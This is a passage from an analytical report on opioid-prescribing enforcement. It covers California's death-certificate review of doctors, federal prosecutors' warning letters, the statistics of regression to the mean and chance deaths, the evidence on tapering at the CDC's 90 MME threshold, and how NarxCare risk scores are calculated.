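Even the later figure can be interpreted in more than one way. Of the board's 520 cases (some doctors had more than one), 75 led to accusations. The board closed 151 after finding no violation and 133 after finding only a "simple departure", a lapse from the standard of care that it did not think warranted discipline. If the flag was meant to find doctors who deserved a formal charge, its positive predictive value was about 14%. If any lapse counts, it was about 40%. The board gave 23% in its *Annual Report 2018-2019*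 (2019), but that figure includes doctors it had already acted against. About 140 cases are not in any of the outcomes the board listed in 2020.

Being flagged could be a burden for a doctor even if the board found nothing wrong. In *How one reporter accidentally stumbled on a state-wide prescribing investigation*, Cheryl Clark, the reporter who brought the project to public notice, describes what happened to her neighbor Paul Speckart, a San Diego internist. He and a partner spent hours documenting care they had given more than six years earlier, and the board cleared both. A few weeks later, three of Speckart's living patients received letters saying that the board was reviewing the quality of his care and intended to subpoena their records if they didn't agree to release them.

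### A three-year window

The board looked for anyone who had prescribed a controlled drug to the dead person in the three years before they died, whether or not that prescription had caused the death. A doctor who prescribed a week of codeine after surgery in 2010 could therefore be flagged when the patient died in 2012 of methadone from another source. The expert reader was supposed to discard such matches, and often did, but the rule left that reader with a very large number of doctors to review.

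California's project also tied several doctors to each death. In San Diego County, people who died of prescription overdoses in 2015 and 2016 had filled prescriptions for dangerous drugs from five to six prescribers in their last year, according to AARP's *Doctors Prescribe Less Opioids*. At most a few of those prescribers can have contributed much to the death. Awesome Capital also reported that North Carolina's medical board used a narrower rule, looking only at doctors who had two or more patients die in one year and had prescribed opioids to them within 60 days of death.

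Ako Jacintho, an addiction specialist in San Francisco, learned of his patient's death from the board's letter. The patient had died in 2012 of methadone combined with diphenhydramine, an antihistamine sold without a prescription. Jacintho had refilled the methadone the day before the death but had never prescribed the antihistamine, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Call California's Probe Of Opioid Deaths A 'Witch Hunt'*. The board, which can file complaints itself, told him that someone had filed one and threatened to fine him $1,000 a day if he replied late. More than a year later, he still didn't know whether he would face an accusation.

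### Why the board did not wait for complaints

Medical boards usually act on complaints, and defenders of the project argue that complaints miss this kind of harm. As with pill mills, addicted patients seldom report the doctor who supplies them, and patients who have died cannot. A death certificate has an advantage over a ranking by dose because it establishes that someone was harmed.

The worst cases support the project's defenders. Clark (2019), in *Death Certificate Project Accuses 64 Calif. Doctors*, describes a 63-page accusation against a doctor who had written 370 prescriptions for one patient, more than 200 of them for oxycodone. Two of his patients died of overdoses, and he gave up his license. Carmen Balber of Consumer Watchdog, who had read many of the accusations, noted that some doctors had prescribed huge doses without examining the patient. Kirchmeyer said in 2018 that the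 board already had overprescribing investigations open in about 50 of its roughly 450 cases. This overlap suggests that the method identified the right sort of doctor, but also that the board had already found some of them through ordinary complaints.

Doctors objected that the board was judging old prescriptions by new standards. Its expert readers looked for dangerous drug combinations and for doses above 90 MME, a figure that became widely known only with the CDC's 2016 guideline. KQED's *Death Certificate Project Aims to Weed Out Doctors Overprescribing Opioids in California* reports that the board's own guidelines in 2012 and 2013 called opioids a cornerstone of treatment for some kinds of pain. Even Andrew Kolodny, a prominent critic of opioid prescribing who runs Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, told the medical magazine *Proto* (2019) that it was unfair to discipline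 doctors retroactively for aggressive prescribing in 2012. He would, however, investigate a doctor who raised a dose in 2018 and whose patient then died.

That objection would no longer apply once the board moved on to recent deaths, but a second one would. About a quarter of the first 23 accused doctors practiced in San Diego County, which has 11% of the state's physicians. Some doctors suspected that the county's medical examiner was more diligent than others about testing bodies for drugs. If so, the project had a form of label bias, because a careless doctor was less likely to be flagged in a county that seldom ran the tests. The board answered that it had reviewed deaths from every county, which doesn't address differences in testing. The numbers are too small to show whether the suspicion was right.

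Doctors also said the project made their colleagues refuse pain patients. Robert Wailes, a pain specialist and a trustee of the California Medical Association, said primary care doctors were increasingly afraid to prescribe and their patients were turning up at pain clinics. These doctors have a stake in the dispute, but there is wider evidence that doctors refuse such patients.

The board changed its method for the second round, which used deaths from 2019. An expert who noticed a suspicious prescriber in a dead patient's history would now read a report on that doctor's overall prescribing. The board would then drop doctors who posed no risk to the public before contacting them. It said it wanted fewer such doctors to go through a formal investigation.

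The change seems to have worked. The Medical Board of California's *Prescription Review Program* (2022), a poster, gives totals of 6,935 deaths reviewed and 578 cases opened by April 2022. Subtracting the first round leaves 4,241 deaths and 58 cases, so the rate fell from 19 cases per 100 deaths to fewer than two. Some of that drop must reflect the spread of illegal fentanyl and the decline in prescribing between 2013 and 2019. The totals are also somewhat unreliable, since the poster lists nine doctors placed on probation, while the board had counted 20 in 2020. Still, the second database check puts no burden on doctors and probably spared many of them a letter.

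### Warning letters from federal prosecutors

In late 2018, some federal prosecutors began writing to doctors they had no plans to charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced in *Prescriber notification initiative for opioids* that it had identified about 30 prescribers who had prescribed opioids in much larger quantities or doses than their peers, or to patients at high risk of abuse or diversion. The office also said the Justice Department wanted to cut opioid prescriptions by a third in three years. This goal made prescription volume the target rather than a proxy, since a district could meet it without stopping any illegitimate prescriptions.

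Federal prosecutors in Boston wrote to doctors who had prescribed an opioid to a patient who died within 60 days or who later died of an opioid overdose, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *U.S. Attorney Issues Warning to Opioid Prescribers*. As worded, the first criterion covers deaths from any cause, like the count that Sessions had described in 2017, and the second has no time limit. U.S. Attorney Andrew Lelling told Boston 25 News that he wanted to "use the authority of my office" to remind prescribers to be careful.

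Wisconsin's two U.S. Attorneys sent the largest of these three mailings in February 2019, notifying more than 180 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners that they prescribed at high levels compared with others (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, *U.S. Attorneys Issue Warnings to Opioid Prescribers*). A month later, WITF reported that U.S. Attorney David Freed had sent letters in central Pennsylvania to more than 300 of about 7,000 doctors whose records prosecutors had examined, or roughly 4% (*U.S. Attorney flags over 300 Pa. doctors for opioid prescriptions*, 2019). Freed conceded that a recipient's numbers might just reflect the type of practice.

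Prosecutors in all five districts did not accuse anyone. The Massachusetts, Georgia and Pennsylvania offices had made no finding that recipients had broken the law, and the Wisconsin offices acknowledged that the prescriptions might be medically appropriate. In Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Opioid Warning Letters*, four lawyers at the firm Thompson Hine, two of them former federal prosecutors, objected to such letters. Prosecutors normally send a "target letter" only to someone against whom they have substantial evidence of a crime. The new letters seemed to rest on a statistical anomaly and no investigation, yet the lawyers thought any recipient would be prudent to hire counsel. Their firm represents health care clients and could benefit from that advice. They thought that if anyone sent such letters, it should be medical regulators.

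### Deaths that accumulate by chance

A rule like the one in Massachusetts flags some doctors simply because they have many patients, or old and sick ones. Suppose that a doctor prescribes opioids every month to *n* patients, and that each has a probability *q* of dying in a given year from causes unrelated to the prescribing. Because the prescriptions never lapse, every one of these deaths falls within 60 days of a prescription. The doctor should expect *nq* deaths a year, and if the deaths are independent, the probability of at least one is

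1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to three invented practices whose doctors all prescribe perfectly.

| Practice | Opioid patients | Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Pain clinic | 200 | 1.5% | 3 | 95% |
| Nursing home doctor | 100 | 10% | 10 | over 99.9% |

Each year, the nursing home doctor will get a letter, the pain clinic will nearly always get one, and about one in five of the family doctors will get one.

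Counting only overdose deaths greatly reduces chance matches between doctors and deaths, but a long window brings some of them back. Suppose that 0.05% of a doctor's patients die of an overdose each year, whatever the doctor does. A doctor with 100 patients who filled a prescription in the last 60 days has about a 5% chance of being matched to at least one death in a year. If that doctor prescribed a controlled drug to 600 people over the last three years, many of them only once, the chance is 26%. Over two years of deaths, as in the California project, it is 45%. North Carolina's requirement of two deaths in a year would reduce the first doctor's chance to about 0.1%.

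A better rule would compare a practice's deaths with the number expected. An investigator who sorted by raw count would visit the nursing home first, even though its ten deaths are the expected number. Three deaths among the family doctor's 50 patients would happen by chance about once in 500 years.

### Wisconsin's claim of success

A year after their mailing, the Wisconsin prosecutors published a comparison of the opioids that recipients had prescribed in two two-year periods, based on Medicare data. *U.S. Attorneys Mark Opioid Warning Letter Anniversary*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, reports that the total fell by about 20% in the state's western district and 29% in the eastern one. The prosecutors said that the letters "appear to have amplified" a decline already under way.

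The earlier period ran from July 2016 to June 2018 and the later one from July 2017 to June 2019, so they overlap by a year. The letters went out in early February 2019, so only the last five of the later period's 24 months came after them.

Given those dates, most of the decline must have happened before the letters existed. Suppose recipients had prescribed a steady 1 unit a month until the letters arrived. The earlier period would then total 24 units. A 20% fall would bring the later period down to 19.2, of which 19 had already been prescribed before anyone opened a letter. The western recipients would have had to cut their prescribing by 96% immediately. A 29% fall would require a total of about 17, which is impossible even if every eastern recipient had stopped completely.

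Part of the decline in the recipients' prescribing reflected the statewide trend. The prosecutors reported that opioid prescriptions in Wisconsin fell by 30% between 2016 and 2019, or about 11% a year. The recipients' prescribing fell faster than that between two periods one year apart, which is the best evidence that the letters reduced prescribing. But the prosecutors chose the recipients because their prescribing was high, and prescribing in a group chosen that way usually falls faster than everyone else's.

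The reason is regression to the mean. A doctor's total in any one year combines a usual level with temporary circumstances, such as a colleague's sick leave or one patient on an enormous dose. The doctors at the top of a list for one year include an unusual number whose circumstances pushed them up that year. In the next year most of those circumstances pass, and the group's average drops even if nobody does anything. If *x* is a doctor's figure in the first year, *m* the average for all doctors and *r* the correlation between one year's figures and the next, then under simple assumptions

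expected figure next year = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*).

If average prescribing is 100 and the correlation between one year and the next is 0.9, which would mean that prescribing is very stable, a doctor at 500 would be expected to fall to 460 the next year, a drop of 8%. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected figure is 420, a drop of 16%. Combined with the state's 11% fall, these give total falls of roughly 18% and 25% without any letters. The correlations are invented, and the Wisconsin data might imply smaller or larger ones. Still, the prosecutors' figures look much like the falls that would be expected if no letters had been sent.

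The prosecutors could have tested the letters' effect by sending them to a randomly chosen half of their list first and to the other half a few months later. Regression to the mean and the state trend would have affected both halves equally, so any difference between them would have been due to the letters.

### Letters tested against a control group

Medicare had already tested whether letters could curb overprescribing. *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) studied 1,518 prescribers whose Schedule II prescribing far exceeded that of peers in the same state and specialty. On average, they accounted for about five times as many prescriptions as those peers, and 21% had already faced a fraud or abuse investigation. In September 2014, Medicare sent a random half of them letters comparing their prescribing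 with their peers'. Over the next 90 days, the recipients prescribed 0.8% more than the control group, a difference well within chance. The team could rule out a decrease of more than 1.4%.

The Medicare result shows that a letter telling doctors they are outliers can easily have no effect, and that an experiment can detect this cheaply. It doesn't prove that Wisconsin's letters did nothing, because Medicare's letter mentioned no penalties, whereas the Wisconsin prosecutors warned of criminal charges, and the post office returned 131 of Medicare's 760 letters. If Wisconsin's prescribers varied about as much as Medicare's, a trial with 180 of them would have measured the effect to within about six percentage points, precise enough to confirm or refute a fall of 20%.

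A different letter did change prescribing. Researchers in San Diego County identified 170 people who had died of overdoses involving prescription drugs between July 2015 and June 2016, and 861 clinicians who had prescribed to them in the year before death. They randomized by patient, so either all of a patient's prescribers were sent a letter or none were. The county medical examiner introduced the letter as a courtesy communication, named the patient, gave the date of death, and included the CDC's advice on safer prescribing. The USC Schaeffer Center, in *Informing Clinicians of a Patient's Fatal Overdose Changes Their Prescriber Behavior*, describes the tone as supportive.

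Over the next three months, the total MME dispensed on the recipients' prescriptions fell by 9.7% relative to the control group. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a one-year follow-up of 809 of the clinicians. Between the fourth and twelfth months the difference was still 7.1%, with a confidence interval of 0.4% to 13.8%, so the lasting effect could be close to nothing. Recipients also continued to start fewer new patients on opioids.

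The control group in this trial shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison like Wisconsin's can be. The letter recipients' average fell 60%, from about 328 MME per week before the letters to 132 in the later months. The average for clinicians who got no letter fell 57%, from 329 to 142. A county that sent letters to everyone and compared only before and after would have credited the letters with the full 60% drop, more than eight times the effect the trial found.

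Jason Doctor, who led the research, suggested in *Psychiatric News* (2018) that clinicians may take more care when they think someone is watching, and that news of a death may be especially influential when it comes from the medical examiner. The trial can't separate these two explanations. It does show that doctors, on average, respond to news of a patient's death that comes without an accusation, a deadline or a threatened fine. Jacintho learned of his patient's death several years later, from a letter that included all three.

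The San Diego team measured only prescribing, not whether the recipients' patients had more or less pain, went into withdrawal, turned to street drugs or overdosed. The 9.7% fall could consist of prescriptions that no one needed, or of cuts to patients who had been stable for years. In the follow-up, the drop in new patients lasted, but the letters made no detectable difference to prescriptions of 50 or 90 MME and above in the later months, so recipients had probably not kept forcing high-dose patients onto lower doses. This is mildly reassuring because *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, a study of almost 200,000 people on stable long-term opioid therapy, linked tapering to a small increase in overdose or suicide.

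Researchers can track what happens to patients after their doctors receive warning letters. In 2015, Medicare randomly chose half of the primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often give to people with dementia, and sent each of them three warning letters. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* followed the patients of doctors in this trial through 2018. No prosecutor who wrote to opioid prescribers appears to have published anything comparable.

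## The 90-milligram dose threshold

Qlarant, California's expert readers and federal prosecutors in Wisconsin all used the figure of 90 MME a day, which comes from the CDC's 2016 advice to primary care doctors.

### From advice to a limit

The 2016 CDC guideline made 12 recommendations about opioids for chronic pain. It was voluntary, applied to outpatient primary care, and excluded active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. It recommended that doctors start patients on the lowest effective dose, reassess the benefits and risks before reaching 50 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day, and avoid increasing the dose to 90 MME or more, or "carefully justify" doing so. It also stated that no dose is free of risk. For patients already above 90 MME, it advised doctors to explain the evidence and offer help with a gradual reduction.

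Other organizations dropped much of the guideline's context when they adopted the number. They treated advice about raising a dose as a limit on doses that patients had taken for years, and applied advice for primary care to pain specialists. This happened partly because an insurer's software can calculate from a claim whether a prescription exceeds 90 MME, but can't determine whether the doctor had a good reason for it. The CDC had also promoted the guideline through partnerships with health systems and insurers, according to Dowell and colleagues, so it reached the organizations best able to turn the number into a rule.

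The rules varied in strictness. In 2016, Maine's legislature capped most patients' combined daily dose at 100 MME. In 2018, Arizona's barred new prescriptions above 90 MME but exempted patients continuing an earlier prescription, which was much closer to the CDC's advice. Since 2019, Medicare drug plans have had to alert the pharmacist when a patient's combined daily dose reaches 90 MME, and the pharmacist is then supposed to consult the prescriber. Plans may also block claims at 200 MME or more unless they grant an exception. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues note in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* that some health systems and states applied strict limits with few exceptions, regardless of the individual patient's risk.

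Extending a dose ceiling from new patients to existing ones requires people already above it to taper, with a risk of withdrawal. A patient on 300 MME a day who reduces the current dose by 10% each month needs a year to get below 90, and a rule that takes effect on a fixed date may not allow that much time.

Tapering became much more common after 2016. *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* (Yang, Prajapati et al., 2025) cites research finding that about 53% of patients on high-dose long-term therapy had their doses reduced or stopped. The data rarely show how many of those patients agreed to the change.

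### The corrections of 2019 and 2022

In April 2019, three people who wrote the CDC guideline objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to how others were using it. They criticized inflexible dose limits and wrote that the guideline did not support abrupt tapering or sudden discontinuation. That month, the Food and Drug Administration reported serious harm, including suicide, among patients whose opioids had been stopped suddenly. It required new labels advising doctors to taper gradually and to fit the taper to each patient.

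In the 2022 guideline, Dowell and colleagues removed the 50 and 90 MME figures from the recommendations, although the supporting text still discusses 50 as a point beyond which many patients gain little. For patients who already take opioids, they advised doctors to weigh the risks of changing the dose as well as of continuing it, and not to stop opioids abruptly unless there are signs of a life-threatening problem such as an impending overdose. The guideline now covers short-term as well as chronic pain, and also applies to clinicians outside primary care, including dentists. It excludes pain from sickle cell disease, cancer pain and palliative care. Dowell and colleagues warned against treating any of the guideline as "inflexible standards of care".

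The CDC can't repeal state laws or rewrite insurers' policies, so their dose limits can remain in force after it withdraws its own number. Maine, Arizona and Medicare all kept their figures after the 2022 guideline came out. It is uncertain how many other limits remain in force in 2026, because the survey of state laws that Larochelle and colleagues cite ends in 2019. About half of the states also limit first prescriptions for short-term pain to seven days or less, but those laws don't restrict the daily dose.

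### Why dose predicts overdose

Because large doses can stop a person's breathing, the risk of overdose rises steeply with dose. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (Zhou, Pak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research in which patients on 50 to 99 MME a day had about twice the risk of dying of an overdose as those on less than 20, and patients on 100 or more had up to nine times the risk. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern among Medicare patients aged 65 and over. After they adjusted for illnesses and other medicines, the odds of an overdose were 1.8 times as high at 20 to 50 MME as below 20, and 3.5 times as high at 50 or more.

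Part of this gradient probably reflects the patients rather than the drug, because people on large doses tend to have worse pain and more illness. Still, dose is a reasonable proxy for risk, and much better than a doctor's total volume. The reason for drawing the line at 90 is less clear, because none of these figures shows a sudden jump there and a high threshold misses most of the harm. Of the 1,333 older patients in the Medicare study who overdosed, 57% had been taking less than 50 MME a day three to four months earlier.

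Most patients above the threshold also come to no recorded harm. Larochelle and colleagues followed people on steady doses who had shown no signs of misuse. Among those on 90 MME or more, about 1.1% had an overdose, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in their insurance records within about ten months. A flag at 90 MME meant to predict these events would therefore have had a positive predictive value of about 1% in this group. That value would be higher in a group that included people who misuse opioids, but nearly everyone flagged would still have none of these events.

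A high-dose flag is good enough for some purposes, such as deciding when to prescribe naloxone. At least 17 states require or recommend that doctors prescribe it alongside opioids when a patient has risk factors such as a high dose. Patients who never need the naloxone lose very little, but those whose doses are cut because of the same flag may go into withdrawal.

### Why a lower dose need not mean a lower risk

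Comparisons between dose groups show that patients on 60 MME overdose less often than patients on 150, but the groups are made up of different people. A patient whose dose is cut from 150 to 60 to meet a limit may not have the same overdose risk as someone who was always on 60. That patient may be in severe pain or withdrawal, may have lost tolerance, and may look for opioids elsewhere.

Buying opioids illegally has become far riskier since fentanyl came to dominate the market. In *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues (2022) suggest this may explain the overdoses they found among patients in British Columbia who had stopped their prescriptions. Fentanyl was involved in more than 73% of the province's overdose deaths during their study. People often seek opioids outside a prescription to relieve pain. In 2020, about 65%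 of Americans who misused prescription opioids said their main reason was to relieve physical pain, and about 2% said they were hooked.

A small number of patients who switch to street drugs can outweigh the benefit to everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's yearly risk of overdose is *h* = 1% at the present dose and *l* = 0.7% at a lower one, provided that they take only what the doctor prescribes. Suppose also that the risk is *f* = 10% for anyone who makes up the difference with street fentanyl. The taper then increases overdoses if the share of patients who do this is greater than

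(*h* − *l*) / (*f* − *l*) = 0.3 / 9.3, or about 3%.

The insurer's records would show lower doses in either case.

### What happened when doses fell

Three studies used American insurance claims to follow patients who had been on steady doses of at least 50 MME a day. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli and colleagues, 2021) compared periods after a taper with periods without one. It covered more than 110,000 adults, according to AusDoc's *Rapid tapering of opioids linked to overdose, suicidality*. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) compared the records of 19,377 people from the same cohort before their doses were reduced and one to two years after the taper began. Larochelle and colleagues studied 199,836 people, using a design meant to imitate a randomized trial.

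The table gives their results. The rates for Agnoli's team come from AAFP's *What are the risks of tapering chronic opioids?*, a summary for family doctors. All the ratios are adjusted for other differences, so they don't always match the rates exactly.

| Study | Outcome | No taper | Taper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli | Overdose, per 100 person-years | 5.5 | 9.3 | 1.68 |
| Agnoli | Mental health crisis, per 100 person-years | 3.3 | 7.6 | 2.28 |
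| Fenton | Overdose or withdrawal, per 100 person-years | 3.5 | 5.4 | 1.57 |
| Fenton | Mental health crisis, per 100 person-years | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.52 |
| Larochelle | Opioid overdose, within about ten months | 0.35% | 0.41% | 1.16 |
| Larochelle | Suicidal thoughts or attempt, within about ten months | 0.63% | 0.73% | 1.16 |

Fenton's team had expected the opposite, that patients might struggle during a taper but would be safer once they settled at a lower dose. Their main outcome includes emergency visits for alcohol intoxication and for withdrawal, which a taper can cause directly. When they counted only drug overdoses, the ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.40.

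Agnoli's team also found that for each 10% increase in the speed of the fastest monthly dose reduction, overdoses were 9% more common and mental health crises 18% more common. One would expect this pattern if tapering caused the harm, but also if doctors cut doses fastest for the patients who worried them most.

### Patients who were already in trouble

A doctor may taper a patient because the patient is drinking heavily, running out of pills early or becoming depressed. These problems also lead to overdoses and suicide attempts, so tapered patients could do worse even if the taper had no effect.

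A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that patients in trouble have 10 crises per 100 people a year and other patients have 2, whether or not their doses are tapered. If 200 of 1,000 tapered patients are in trouble, that group will have 20 + 16 = 36 crises a year. If 50 of 1,000 untapered patients are in trouble, that group will have 5 + 19 = 24. The tapered group's rate is 1.5 times as high, about the ratio Fenton's team found, even though tapering has no effect in this example.

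Fenton and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing each patient's outcomes before and after a taper. A long history of depression or a difficult childhood is the same in both periods, so it can't explain a change, but a new problem can. For example, a patient who lost a job and started drinking in the month before the taper would look safe in the first period and unsafe in the second. The first period may also look too safe because patients needed a year of nearly unchanged doses to qualify for the study. Someone who overdosed during that year would often have had a dose change and been excluded. The results held up when the team added patients who had not tapered at first, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

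The results by final dose are hard to explain if low doses are themselves dangerous. Patients who had stopped opioids by the start of the second period had an overdose ratio of 0.86, with a confidence interval that includes no change. Patients who were back near their original dose, about a quarter of the total, had a ratio of 1.93. Perhaps struggling patients went back up, or perhaps repeated dose changes are themselves dangerous. The figures don't show that stopping is safe either, since the analysis left out nearly three in ten tapers because the patient had no follow-up after the first year, and some of those patients may have died.

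Larochelle and colleagues addressed the problem by excluding patients whose records showed a diagnosis of addiction, a previous overdose, more than three prescribers or at least two early refills. They also weighted the remaining patients so that the groups were similar in age, dose, mental illness and other recorded factors.

The researchers then had to decide when a taper starts, which is difficult because a taper appears in claims data only as later, smaller prescriptions. If they required two months of smaller prescriptions, a patient who died in the second week of a taper would never count as tapered, and tapering would look safer than it was. To avoid this error, called immortal time bias, they made three copies of each patient's record and assigned one to each strategy: a steady dose, a taper or an abrupt stop. They dropped a copy once the patient's prescriptions no longer fitted its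 strategy. An early overdose therefore counted under every strategy the patient might still have been following.

A small increase in risk remained. The combined risk of overdose, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt was 0.96% on a steady dose and 1.10% with a taper, or about one extra event for every 670 people tapered. The ratio was 1.15 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). Earlier studies had reported much larger ratios. Among veterans who stopped opioids, the ratio for suicide or overdose ranged from 1.7 to 6.8 depending on how long they had been treated, and a study of Oregon Medicaid patients found a ratio of 4.5 for suicide after tapering. Larochelle's team argued that confounding and other biases had probably inflated at least some of these ratios.

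The study found no statistically significant difference in risk between stopping abruptly and keeping a steady dose, but this doesn't show that stopping abruptly is safe. The estimated risk after an abrupt stop was 1.28%, higher than for a taper. The study had fewer than 7,000 such episodes, so the true difference from a steady dose could be anywhere from a reduction of 0.03 percentage points to an increase of 0.74. Some of these patients also went back to opioids within months. The data came from insurance claims, so the study may have missed some of the most important outcomes after a sudden stop, such as the death of a person who used fentanyl alone at home and never reached medical care.

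The lack of any benefit from tapering matters more for a dose limit than the size of the remaining harm. Patients on steady doses of 50 to 89 MME had a risk of 0.69%, compared with 1.02% for those on 90 to 199. If dose alone explained that gap, patients who tapered from the higher range should have moved toward 0.69%, but their risk was 1.23%. Their doses had typically fallen by only about 30%, so many would still have been above 90, but even a partial reduction should have helped a little. For patients who started on 200 MME or more, the group that a limit affects most, the risk was 1.25% on a steady dose and 1.64% with a taper. The estimated risk was lower with a taper only in the lowest range, where the 90 MME limit doesn't apply, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

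Tapered patients may still have been worse off than their records showed. But for tapering to have helped them, the difference would have to be large enough to cancel the benefit and also produce a 15% increase, even after the study excluded everyone with recorded signs of misuse. This is possible, but nobody has shown it.

### Evidence on the other side

The best evidence for tapering comes from patients who had not been on high doses for long. Zhou and colleagues studied 12,866 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California who had recently reached six months on at least 50 MME a day. Kaiser runs its own clinics and pharmacies and had a program to reduce opioid use. Of the 7,372 patients whose doses began to fall within the next three months, 33 (0.45%) overdosed in the following year, compared with 42 (0.76%) of the 5,494 others. The adjusted ratio was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.33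 to 0.82).

This result fits the biology, since someone who has taken a high dose for months has had less time to adapt than someone who has taken it for a decade. It also fits the CDC's original advice, which mainly aimed to keep doses from rising. But selection can bias results in favor of tapering as well as against it. For example, a patient whose back injury is healing will need less medication and is also less likely to overdose. The study had only 75 overdoses and did not measure suicide attempts. Kaiser's patients had pharmacists and doctors who worked for the same organization, which is very different from getting a letter announcing that an insurer will no longer pay.

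Kennedy and colleagues followed 14,037 people in British Columbia for a median of 3.7 years, counting both hospital visits and deaths recorded by coroners. Among patients without a diagnosis of addiction, overdoses were 1.44 times as common after stopping opioids as during continued treatment, but the ratio for tapering was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.53. The tapering ratio was 1.59 before adjustment, so most of the apparent harm from tapering came from differences between the patients.

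Patients with an addiction diagnosis who were not on addiction medication such as methadone had a ratio of 3.18 after stopping but 0.31 during a taper. Doctors may have watched these patients closely while reducing their doses, or tapered only those who were doing well. The study may also have immortal time bias, because patients had to survive until their second dose reduction to count as tapered.

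About 70% of the Canadian patients took less than 50 MME a day, so few would have run into a 90 MME limit. The study also counted any gap of seven days or more as stopping, and 91% of the patients had at least one. Many of these gaps probably didn't result from a decision to end treatment. The results support the advice against stopping suddenly, but they provide little evidence about forced reductions from very high doses.

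Even the Medicare study's finding about deaths is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues compared how doses had changed over the preceding four months in patients who overdosed or died and in similar patients who had not. Compared with a steady dose, reductions of more than 40% a month were associated with 0.74 times the odds of an overdose but 1.28 times the odds of death from any cause. The higher odds of death may reflect how the researchers measured dose. They treated a patient with no opioid prescription in the last 30 days as having a dose of zero, so someone who spent their final month in the hospital, and filled nothing at a pharmacy, would appear to have been tapered rapidly just before death. Rising doses were also associated with more deaths, perhaps because dying people often have worsening pain.

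In an abstract in Pagé's *Book of Posters* (2025), Dhillon and colleagues pooled 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants. Tapering was associated with 1.78 times the odds of suicide and 1.58 times the odds of a mental health crisis. The odds ratio for overdose was 1.09, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.50, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a substantial harm. They rated the evidence as low quality. Pooling makes the estimates more precise but can't remove a bias that the studies share, and 14 of the 15 relied on administrative records.

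Larochelle and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which tapering improved pain, function and quality of life, though again the evidence was of low quality. The small studies behind such findings mostly involved patients who had support and had often chosen to reduce their dose. They are a good argument for offering a taper, but a dose limit doesn't give patients that choice.

### Why the question is still open

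A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered running its own study that imitated a clinical trial of tapering among veterans, but decided against it. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) reviews 31 studies and explains the decision. Doctors often taper because of suspicions that have no billing code, so statistical adjustment cannot fully account for them. Small differences in how researchers define a taper can also reverse the result.

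The committee considered a study of 207,204 veterans, which followed a design that an earlier committee had proposed. Small dose reductions made no difference to deaths from any cause. Large reductions were associated with 23% more deaths, but with no clear difference in suicides. The committee noted that these findings depended heavily on reasonable choices about design, statistics and measurement. It concluded that another study of the same kind was unlikely to resolve the question.

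Claims data also can't show what a taper was like for the patient. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a plan to recruit bereaved relatives and friends for a study of individual suicides that followed a reduction in opioids. According to the protocol, there is no central list of such families, so finding them is a large part of the work.

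Randomized trials would solve the problem of patients who were already in trouble, and the committee found 14 of them under way in June 2024. Most will measure pain and daily functioning, and few, if any, will be large enough to measure deaths. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Larochelle's team found, a trial would need more than 70,000 people in each group. The participants will also be volunteers who agree to let researchers decide whether to reduce their dose. Several studies have found that many long-term patients don't want to taper, so these volunteers are probably quite different from patients whose insurers have refused to pay for more than 90 MME.

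## Overdose risk scores for patients

NarxCare, a program that runs on top of state PDMPs, condenses each patient's prescription record into several three-digit scores, including one for the risk of a fatal overdose. Bamboo Health, a Kentucky company formerly known as Appriss Health, makes the program. According to its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare.

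Doctors and pharmacists see the scores when they look up a patient. Some electronic record systems put them next to the patient's height, weight and allergies (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023, *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support*). The company encourages doctors to view the scores early in a visit, so some will know a patient's score before the patient tells them what is wrong.

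### How a prescription record becomes a score

Bamboo Health has published most of the arithmetic behind NarxCare's three Narx Scores, which cover narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants, although critics often call NarxCare a black box. The company's user manual, *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), includes a worked example of an opioid score for a hypothetical patient.

The software counts the people who prescribed controlled drugs to the patient, the pharmacies that filled the prescriptions, and the days on which prescriptions overlapped. It also adds up the patient's MME and sedatives. It calculates these five measures for the last 60 days, six months, year and two years, and converts each result to a value from 0 to 99, roughly the patient's percentile among everyone in the state's database. It averages each measure's values across the four periods, then takes a weighted average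 of the five measures, with a weight of three for MME, two for overlaps and one for each of the others.

The patient in the example has averages of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for MME, 0 for sedatives and 57 for overlaps, which gives

(77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63.

The last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions, in this case two, so the score is 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

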